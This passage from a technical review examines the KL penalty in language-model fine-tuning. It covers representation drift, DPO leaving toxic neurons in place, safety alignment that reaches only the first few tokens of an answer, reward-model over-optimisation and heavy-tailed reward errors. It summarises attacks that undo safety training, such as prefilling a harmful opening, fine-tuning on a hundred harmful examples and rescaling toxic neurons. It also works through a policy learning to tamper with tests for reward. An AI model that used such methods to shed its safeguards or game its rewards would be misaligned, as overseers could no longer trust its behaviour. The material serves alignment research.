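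Supervised fine-tuning moved these measures by 4.96 percentage points on average, in both good and bad directions. Out of 60 combinations of model and measure, the researchers classed 18 as shifted and 32 as equivalent to the starting model to within 5 points. RLVR moved the measures by 1.53 points, with 3 shifted and 47 equivalent. This difference is weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because the RLVR runs had a KL term with a coefficient of 0.005 but also used the policy's own samples and a lower learning rate.

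Elcock and colleagues did isolate the penalty in a second experiment, which repeated supervised fine-tuning on two 3-billion-parameter models with a reverse KL penalty at three strengths. The table covers 112 comparisons for each strength and divides the same tests more finely.

| β | Average drift, percentage points | Shifted | Equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
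| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The best evidence for the overall argument is that a penalty applied only during training on mathematics and code cut the drift on unrelated questions about safety and honesty by about half. The penalty's mathematical form does not guarantee this, so real networks must share enough of their internal representations between prompts for the effect to carry over. However, this reduction required a coefficient of 0.5, and some of it may have come from the model learning less of the new task. The penalty also reduced beneficial changes along with harmful ones, as expected, because it cannot distinguish between them.

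Elcock and colleagues chose seven concepts, such as refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, and collected pairs of opposite examples for each. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of the input, averaged it separately over each side of the pairs, and measured the distance between the two averages before and after training. A ratio of the later distance to the earlier one below 1 means the model separates the two sides less after training.

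Supervised fine-tuning reduced several of these distances, while RLVR mostly preserved them. With the KL penalty, the distances moved back towards their original size. After mathematics training, the refusal ratio in Qwen2.5-3B was 0.87 at $\beta$ = 0.05 and 0.92 at the higher values. Across checkpoints, the absolute correlation between changes in distance and changes in behaviour ranged from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking.

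Outputs and internal representations thus tend to move together, as the argument requires. But the researchers measured the internal state immediately before the model answers, where we would expect some link with the answer. The ratio would also stay at 1 if training moved both averages the same way or rotated the line between them, so it would miss those changes. And the concepts concern how the model behaves, so they don't test whether it still represents geography or chemistry as before.

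One study found evidence against inferring similar internal representations from similar outputs. During supervised fine-tuning, some behaviours, such as sycophancy, worsened early and later partly recovered, but the internal representations moved further from those of the starting model at every checkpoint. A developer who watched only the behaviour would have concluded that the model was returning to its original state. Each model was trained only once per setting, so the smaller differences could be noise, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters.

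### Toxic features that stay in place

If training leaves the internals largely intact, it preserves harmful content as well as useful content. Lee and colleagues studied individual neurons in GPT-2. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly the current internal state activates the neuron, and a value vector, which the neuron adds to that state in proportion to its activation. Some value vectors strongly promoted swear words and insults.

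The researchers then built a set of 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations and trained GPT-2 on it with DPO until the validation loss stopped improving, which took about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with little loss in text quality. Yet every group of weights, including the toxic value vectors, stayed almost identical to its original, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the internal state away from the regions that activate the neurons associated with those vectors.

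DPO had made toxic output unlikely without removing the model's ability to produce it, and the effect was easy to reverse. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons activate more readily. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before this change.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) corrects part of this account. In GPT-2 medium and three larger models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type. Slightly more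 than half moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, leaving a net reduction. When the researchers copied the shifts in four broad groups of neurons, including ones that push against toxicity, Llama's score fell to 0.278.

So damping the toxic neurons is a minor part of what DPO does, especially in the larger models. The value vectors were nearly unchanged in all four models. The reversal by Lee and colleagues still holds for GPT-2, but it is evidence that the capacity for toxic output remained, not that those seven neurons accounted for the improvement.

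Both groups suspect that the KL term in DPO keeps the changes small and spread out, but neither tested this by training a model without it. The comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since GRPO without a penalty left about as many weights unchanged. However, their comparison counts the weights that changed and doesn't measure how far they moved.

### The first tokens of a refusal

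Safety training can also affect mainly the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained chat models with their pretrained versions on harmful requests followed by harmful answers, measuring the divergence between the two models at each token. The divergence was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the pretrained one would.

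A few opening tokens are enough to make a model refuse in ordinary use, because a text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the harmful requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety-trained models almost never gave harmful content by default, but did so more than half the time when given the opening tokens of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps.

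Qi and colleagues explain that once the policy nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever samples the middle of a harmful answer, so reinforcement learning doesn't train it to behave differently there. Changes there also have little effect on the KL penalty. If the policy begins a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a difference of 50 nats over the rest of the answer would add only 0.005 nats to the measured divergence. The policy keeps the reference model's way of continuing such an answer because neither the reward nor the penalty affects it.

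Later theoretical work suggests that the problem has a more basic cause than the choice of reward. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that later tokens in a consistent text already follow from the earlier ones, which leaves little gradient at late positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the token-by-token loss shared by supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, in which early tokens also affect every later prediction.

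Shallow training is not inevitable under either account. Qi and colleagues trained on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence later in the answer and often made the model more resistant to attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Over tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers, the average suppression of unsafe tokens across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, which also made attacks that supply the opening of an answer less effective. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its method also intervenes early in the answer, but it replaces the opening refusal with an explicit assessment of the request and a decision, and the divergence peaks around that decision.

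In these cases, a model's internal state can contain information that its outputs don't show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn partway through an answer and examined the internal state at that point. The longer the answer ran, the easier it was to tell from this state whether the answer was harmful. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens. A model can therefore clearly represent an answer as harmful while still writing it. For the argument about world models, this is the same failure as in the Welsh example, since the representation is present but the output doesn't follow from it.

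### Useful knowledge and harmful capacities

When GPT-2's weights hardly changed, it kept both its ability to predict ordinary text and the neurons that produce insults. Useful knowledge and harmful abilities often cannot be separated even in principle, because a model that can explain why two chemicals are dangerous together has most of what it needs to recommend mixing them. Evidence that training preserved a model's internals is therefore reassuring about its knowledge, but worrying if the reference model could already do harmful things.

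A single $\beta$ gives divergence the same weight on every prompt, but developers want a policy that stays near the reference on ordinary questions and moves far from it where the reference would do harm. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports this pattern after training a reasoning model with verifiable safety rewards. The model's divergence from its base model was high throughout the answers on safety data and very low on general data. A strong penalty on harmful requests would have worked against the goal of making the model safer.

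A large and lasting divergence in the outputs doesn't prove that the capacity is gone, for the same reason that a small divergence doesn't prove that the internals are unchanged. Lee and colleagues ask whether training could eliminate the harmful regions of a network instead of bypassing them, perhaps by updating only the weights that produce the unwanted output, but they leave that experiment to future work.

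## Over-optimisation of the reward model

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to limit over-optimisation by keeping the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model scores accurately. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gave this as one of the penalty's purposes. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still gives reward-model errors as the reason for the penalty.

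Experiments support the idea that a policy can move too far from its starting point, but they provide much less evidence that the KL penalty does anything more than keep it from moving that far.

### Where a reward model is accurate

A reward model has to extrapolate when it scores answers unlike those in its training data, and it will overrate some of them. Reinforcement learning then makes the overrated answers more common, because it favours whatever scores highest.

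Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested whether reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar answers. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to predict its preferences. They modelled which tokens tend to come next in the smaller models' training data, and called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that this model ruled out. They paired answers written during reinforcement learning with the initial model's answers to the same prompts. The smaller reward model picked the better answer 75.91% of the time for supported answers, about as often as on its test set. For unsupported answers it did so 58.10% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

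This is good evidence that reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar answers, though unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on, and by then training had already favoured answers that the reward model overrates.

A second difficulty is that the penalty measures distance from the reference model, not from the reward model's training data. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, trained their final reward model on summaries from many sources, including people and several earlier policies. Suppose the reference model produces two kinds of answer, each 1% of the time, and only one kind appears in the reward model's training comparisons. The penalty treats both kinds alike, although the reward model's scores are reliable only for the kind it was trained on.

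Reward models also make mistakes on familiar answers. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits and checked whether their larger reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while other human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy could exploit this bias towards length by writing slightly longer summaries, without moving far from the reference.

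Stiennon and colleagues also gave an early demonstration of over-optimisation. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using an earlier reward model and a range of penalty coefficients. Labelers compared the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse even as the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. One of the most heavily trained policies was 250 nats from the SFT model, or more than 5 nats per token even for a summary of the maximum length.

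The penalty coefficient gave only rough control over the distance. With the same reward model, coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving the coefficient made the divergence five times as large.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also optimise against a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This procedure defines a new distribution over answers, and its divergence from the reference is at most

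$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive this, let $u$ be the share of the reference's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer from the reference, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ answers must all score lower. The divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

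This gives 1.84 nats at $n$ = 16, 5.91 nats at $n$ = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at $n$ = 60,000.

The formula is exact only if no two answers tie. If the reference model often produces the same answer, extra samples change the outcome less and the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence for reference models that choose evenly among 10 to 10,000 possible answers. With 10 answers, the divergence can never exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, however large $n$ is.

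### True reward as a function of distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward rises and falls as optimisation continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the true utility of an answer. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as better. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs.

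They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO with no KL penalty, and recorded both the proxy and the gold scores. They expressed distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the SFT model from which they started. For small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change, so $d$ is roughly proportional to the size of the change. With the initial policy's gold reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the results well:

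$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

The first is for best-of-n sampling and the second for reinforcement learning. The $\alpha$s and $\beta$s are constants fitted to the measurements. These $\beta$s are unrelated to the penalty coefficient $\beta$, which was zero in these runs.

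Both curves rise, peak and then fall. Setting their derivatives to zero gives the position of the peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} / 2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ | $\exp(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - 1)$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}^2 / 4\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ | $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \exp(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - 1)$ |
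| KL at which all the gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

To illustrate with made-up constants, suppose both $\alpha$s are 1, $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ is 0.2 and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is 0.4. The gold reward then peaks at 1.25 for best-of-n sampling, at 6.25 nats of KL divergence, and at 1.79 for reinforcement learning, at 20 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

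Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fitted all the proxies, while $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold reward peaked at a larger KL divergence. The peak's position is very sensitive to $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$. In the illustration, lowering $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ from 0.40 to 0.36 moves the peak from 20 nats to 35.

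More training data for the proxy also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two main reasons why gold reward falls behind proxy reward. The first is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy are then, on average, only 1 point above the mean in true reward. Noise of this kind makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy score but can't make it fall, though noise with rare extreme values can.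 The second reason is that the proxy becomes unreliable on answers unlike its training data. They think this is mainly responsible for the decline in gold reward, and so for the terms with $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$. If they are right, staying close to the reference can prevent the decline but not the shortfall due to noise.

The gold model is also an imperfect measure of quality. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was about a tornado, and it had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The experiment therefore measured how far two reward models disagree, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it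 leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### The same KL under different methods

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. The divergence of best-of-n sampling grows only with the logarithm of $n$, whereas in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same difference with human judges. When best-of-n and PPO policies had the same average proxy reward, people rated their summaries about equally, but the PPO policy was further from the SFT model.

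Some changes to a policy increase the KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward. Gao and colleagues point out that others could change its behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They conclude that developers should not use KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. A limit of 6 nats that works for best-of-n sampling is a poor guide to the right limit for PPO. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, though PPO reached a higher peak.

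### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty by training the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several penalty coefficients. Policies at the same KL had about the same gold reward, whatever the coefficient. A larger penalty made the KL level off sooner, and the gold reward levelled off with it. The effect on gold reward was like that of stopping an unpenalised run early.

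In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. The higher proxy reward makes sense because the optimum, the reward-tilted reference, has the highest average proxy reward possible at its distance from the reference. The penalty therefore discourages changes that increase KL without raising the proxy reward. A developer who judged the runs by proxy reward and KL would have wrongly concluded that the penalised policies were better.

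With a KL penalty, a run can settle at some distance from the pretrained model and stay there, whereas without one the developer has to stop training at the right moment. But the developer must choose the penalty coefficient in advance, and the run may settle before the true reward peaks or well past that point, so early stopping is still useful.

This was one experiment with one policy size and one proxy size, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's clipping also limited each update, even in the runs without a penalty. Clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

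Lambert disagrees, writing in his textbook on RLHF that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. He cites no experiment for this, so the direct test by Gao and colleagues is better evidence. Human ratings of InstructGPT were poor without a penalty and best with a small one, but they compare different coefficients, not policies at the same KL distance. An effect equivalent to early stopping could therefore explain them too.

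In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with PPO and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the SFT models. Without a KL penalty, the win rate fell substantially late in training. Adding one prevented most of this decline but also limited the improvement. They tracked the win rate over the course of training, not against KL, so their results don't show whether the penalty did more than stop the policy early.

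They got better results by penalising a change inside the network instead of the KL divergence. As PPO training continued, the final layer's output shrank relative to its input, and this change was largest for answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward. With Llama3-8B on a set of requests for help, GPT-4 preferred their method's answers 59% of the time, preferred those from PPO with a KL penalty 11% of the time, and judged the rest ties. If this holds up, a developer can limit over-optimisation while restricting the policy's improvement less than the KL penalty does.

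Dai and colleagues tested a method that assigns the lowest possible value to any token unsupported by the reward model's training data and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. They compared it with KL penalties of several strengths, training a 7-billion-parameter policy and scoring its outputs with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With the KL penalty, gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed near its starting point, whereas with their method it kept rising at larger divergences. Two policies at the same KL can therefore differ in how far they have been over-optimised, depending on whether they moved towards answers that the reward model can score reliably.

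This shows that Gao and colleagues' curve is not a general law relating KL to true reward. It doesn't contradict their finding that gold reward depended only on KL, because they varied only the strength of the penalty. Dai and colleagues also relied on a simulated judge, and note that their method doesn't help if the reward model has learned the wrong preferences.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

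In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and other direct alignment methods over-optimise even though the policy has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of the penalty coefficient $\beta$ and three loss functions. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

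For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL increased. When $\beta$ was small enough to allow a large divergence, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed gap between preferred and rejected answers, kept the KL lower than DPO did and was less prone to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the result supports the general shape more than the exact formula.

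Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by showing how little the loss constrains answers outside the dataset. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference gives each a third of the time. The dataset has two comparisons between A and B, and each answer wins one. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability. A policy that gives each of them half the time is optimal, but so is one that gives C almost every time, even though C is in neither comparison. The first policy is 0.41 nats from the reference and the second is nearly 1.10. An explicit KL penalty would favour the first, but DPO has no separate KL term.

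A tight constraint did not prevent the models from relying on crude features such as answer length either. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone better predicted an answer's log-ratio, which serves as DPO's implicit reward, in smaller models and in models with smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the preferences first. If so, a small KL budget could make a bias towards long answers more prominent.

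### Reading the KL during a run

Developers watch the KL closely during training. According to Lambert, a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. For a given method and reward model, the KL also shows how far optimisation has gone, and a sudden rise is a good reason to inspect the policy's answers.

But a developer can't tell from the KL alone whether the policy has passed the peak. The formulas locate the peak only after someone has fitted their constants to measurements of true reward, and those constants change with the size of the reward model, its training data and the optimisation method. The proxy reward keeps rising past the peak. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward reliably predicted the win rate.

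The developer therefore needs some other measure of quality. One simple option is to split the human comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, and use one to train the language model and the other to check it. Lambert describes such an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), in which gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. But the second model can miss errors that it shares with the first. Dai and colleagues raise the same objection to averaging several reward models, since all of them may overrate the same unfamiliar answers.

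New human judgements of the current policy's answers are more expensive, but they measure the policy's quality directly and can also improve the reward model. For their final reward model, Stiennon and colleagues added more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained against the previous reward model. Those policies had KL divergences of 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the SFT model, so the new reward model was trained on answers at those distances.

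Retraining the reward model this way also changes how far the policy can safely move. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, increases the final gold reward by $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d \log k$. They did not test this result, which assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances of the stages add up. In the earlier illustration, using two stages instead of one would move the peak from 20 nats to 80, so a developer who kept the original limit would stop training long before the gold reward peaked.

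## Rare outputs with extreme rewards

A KL limit can keep the average answer close to the reference and still let one very rare kind of answer become common. Suppose the reference model gives some kind of answer with probability $q$ and the policy gives it with probability $p$. Whatever else has changed, the divergence of the policy from the reference is at least

$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

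This is the KL divergence we get if we record only whether each answer is of that kind. Discarding detail never increases a KL divergence, so the full divergence is at least this large. The policy reaches this minimum if it multiplies the probability of every answer of that kind by one factor and the probability of every other answer by another. The table gives the minimum in nats.

| Probability under the reference | Policy gives it 1% of the time | 10% | 50% |
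|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.76 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 1.75 | 9.67 |

Raising an answer's probability from one in a million under the reference to 1% under the policy is a 10,000-fold increase, but it adds only 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. The log-ratio for that answer is 9.2, but the KL divergence averages over the policy's answers, and only one in a hundred is this one. If the answer were another thousand times rarer under the reference and the policy still gave it 1%, the log-ratio would rise by 6.9 and the KL divergence by only 0.07 nats.

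A KL cap of 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues used for cheerful text, lets the policy give an answer that the pretrained model gives once in a million samples about 76% of the time. Even a cap of 0.01 nats allows that answer 0.16% of the time, 1,600 times the original rate.

The reward determines whether training makes a rare answer common. At the optimum of the penalised objective with $\beta$ = 0.1, an answer with an initial probability of one in a million reaches a probability of 1% if its reward is 0.92 higher than the reward every other answer gets, and 50% if it is 1.38 higher. The penalty therefore protects against rare errors in the reward only if large errors are even rarer.

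### Heavy and light tails

Write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of an answer and $X$ is the error in its score. Over the reference model's answers, the error has some distribution. That distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

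A distribution that is not heavy-tailed is called light-tailed. The bell curve and the exponential distribution are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed. If the error $X$ follows $\Pr(X > x) = e^{-x}$, it exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 answers and 20 about once in 485 million. If it follows the power law $\Pr(X > x) = x^{-3}$, it exceeds 10 once in 1,000 answers and 20 once in 8,000.

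Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed over the reference's answers and has a finite average, then for any target $M$, however high, and any positive $\varepsilon$, however small, the proof constructs a policy with an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference below $\varepsilon$.

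1. Choose a constant $c$ and a much larger threshold $t$.
2. Raise the probability of answers with a proxy reward above $t$ until it equals $c/t$, and scale down all other answers to make room.
3. The favoured answers each earn more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the average reward.
4. The divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/\Pr(U>t))$. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence tends to zero as $t$ rises.

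The table shows this calculation for $c$ = 10. In every row, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 with the power law and about 10 with the exponential tail.

| Threshold | Share of answers above it, after the change | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 9.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.00 nats |

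Kwa and colleagues turn this into a language model by changing the probabilities of whole answers, then calculating the next-token probabilities that give those new probabilities. The argument works because the score depends only on the finished text.

If the true utility is light-tailed, these policies barely increase it. For a normal distribution, a policy at divergence $K$ can raise the average by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, which is 0.02 for the policy in the last row. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the answers are on average almost no better than the reference's.

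Increasing $\beta$ doesn't help, because a policy with an enormous reward and almost no divergence has an enormous penalised reward whatever the value of $\beta$. The normalising sum $Z$ is infinite, so the reward-tilted reference doesn't exist and the objective has no maximum.

### When the penalty does protect utility

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the error $X$ and the utility $V$ are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then the average utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero. The result depends on independence. Since $\exp((V+X)/\beta)$ is the product of $\exp(V/\beta)$ and $\exp(X/\beta)$, tilting the reference by the proxy reward $V+X$ changes the distribution of an independent $V$ exactly as tilting by $V$ alone would. For example, if $V$ and $X$ are normally distributed with variance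 1, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ has a KL divergence of 4 nats from the reference. It raises the averages of $V$ and $X$ by 2 each, so half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in utility.

The theorem as worded is too broad, though, because an exponential tail also counts as light. Suppose utility follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and error follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The optimum then exists only for $\beta$ above 1, where the gain in utility is $1/\beta$. As $\beta$ falls towards 1, the average error grows without limit while the gain in utility stays below 1. The theorem holds for errors whose tails fall faster than every exponential, as a normal distribution's do.

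The independence assumption is the bigger worry, and Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate it. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall as training continued, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that answers with large errors also tend to be bad.

It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of utility. In their counterexample, utility follows a bell curve, mediocre answers (those within one standard deviation of the average) get noisy scores, and all other answers get exact ones. The highest proxy scores then go mostly to mediocre answers that were lucky. If a developer accepts only answers above a rising threshold, the average utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among the mediocre answers, better ones are likelier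 to pass the threshold.)

### Tests of open reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts roughly followed bell curves. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

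The tests measured the tail of the score, not the error, because nobody knows the true utility of these texts. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, since extreme errors would show up in the score unless extreme utilities cancelled them. But 16,000 samples reveal little about outputs much rarer than one in 16,000, which are the outputs the theorem concerns.

The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm developed for attacking safety-trained models. The best one scored 2.24 on Starling, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's ordinary texts. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7. Suppose a policy wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama. Its divergence would be

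$$0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1339.7) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

and its average reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026. (The paper prints both sums with a sign reversed, though its results are right.) For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could always give an answer from the top one in 630,000 of Llama's own.

This exploit would incur far too large a KL penalty to matter. Its log-probability was about −10 per token, which made the sequence nearly as improbable as random tokens. However, the search selected for a high score without regard to KL. A fluent answer that Llama gives once in a million attempts would add 0.08 nats of KL if produced at the same 1% rate, and nothing in this search favored finding one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might still find heavy tails.

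### From possible policies to trained ones

The theorem shows that harmful policies with a low divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other policies also score well under the penalised objective, and think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training. Sampling is another obstacle, because reinforcement learning can reinforce an answer only after the policy has produced it. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million sampled answers. If probabilities had stayed at their original values, an answer with a probability of one in a million would have appeared about twice, and one with a probability of one in $10^{18}$ would almost certainly not have appeared.

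Training can still reach a rare output if the reward rises gradually along the way. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this by training the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. Their proxy reward was a reward model's score, which they treated as true utility, plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

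The run used a controller that adjusts $\beta$ towards a target divergence, but the paper doesn't report what divergence the policy reached. Controllers of this type change $\beta$ slowly, so the penalty may have been too small to offset a reward of that size. The experiment is evidence that an extreme reward can defeat a KL penalty in practice, but it is weaker evidence that training finds the low-divergence policies in the proof.

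The theorem does not apply to bounded rewards, because a higher score can no longer make up for an answer being too rare. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented the result in their PPO run, but warn that clipping can introduce its own errors. For example, investment returns are heavy-tailed, and clipped rewards would penalize a trading system equally for extreme losses of different sizes.

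However, a rare exploit can still take over when the reward is bounded. Suppose that, on a hard problem, a test suite gives a reward of 1 to any answer that tampers with the tests and 0 to everything else the model can write. If the reference model tampers once in a million attempts, the optimal policy tampers 2% of the time at $\beta$ = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at $\beta$ = 0.05.

### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

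The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows slowly. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

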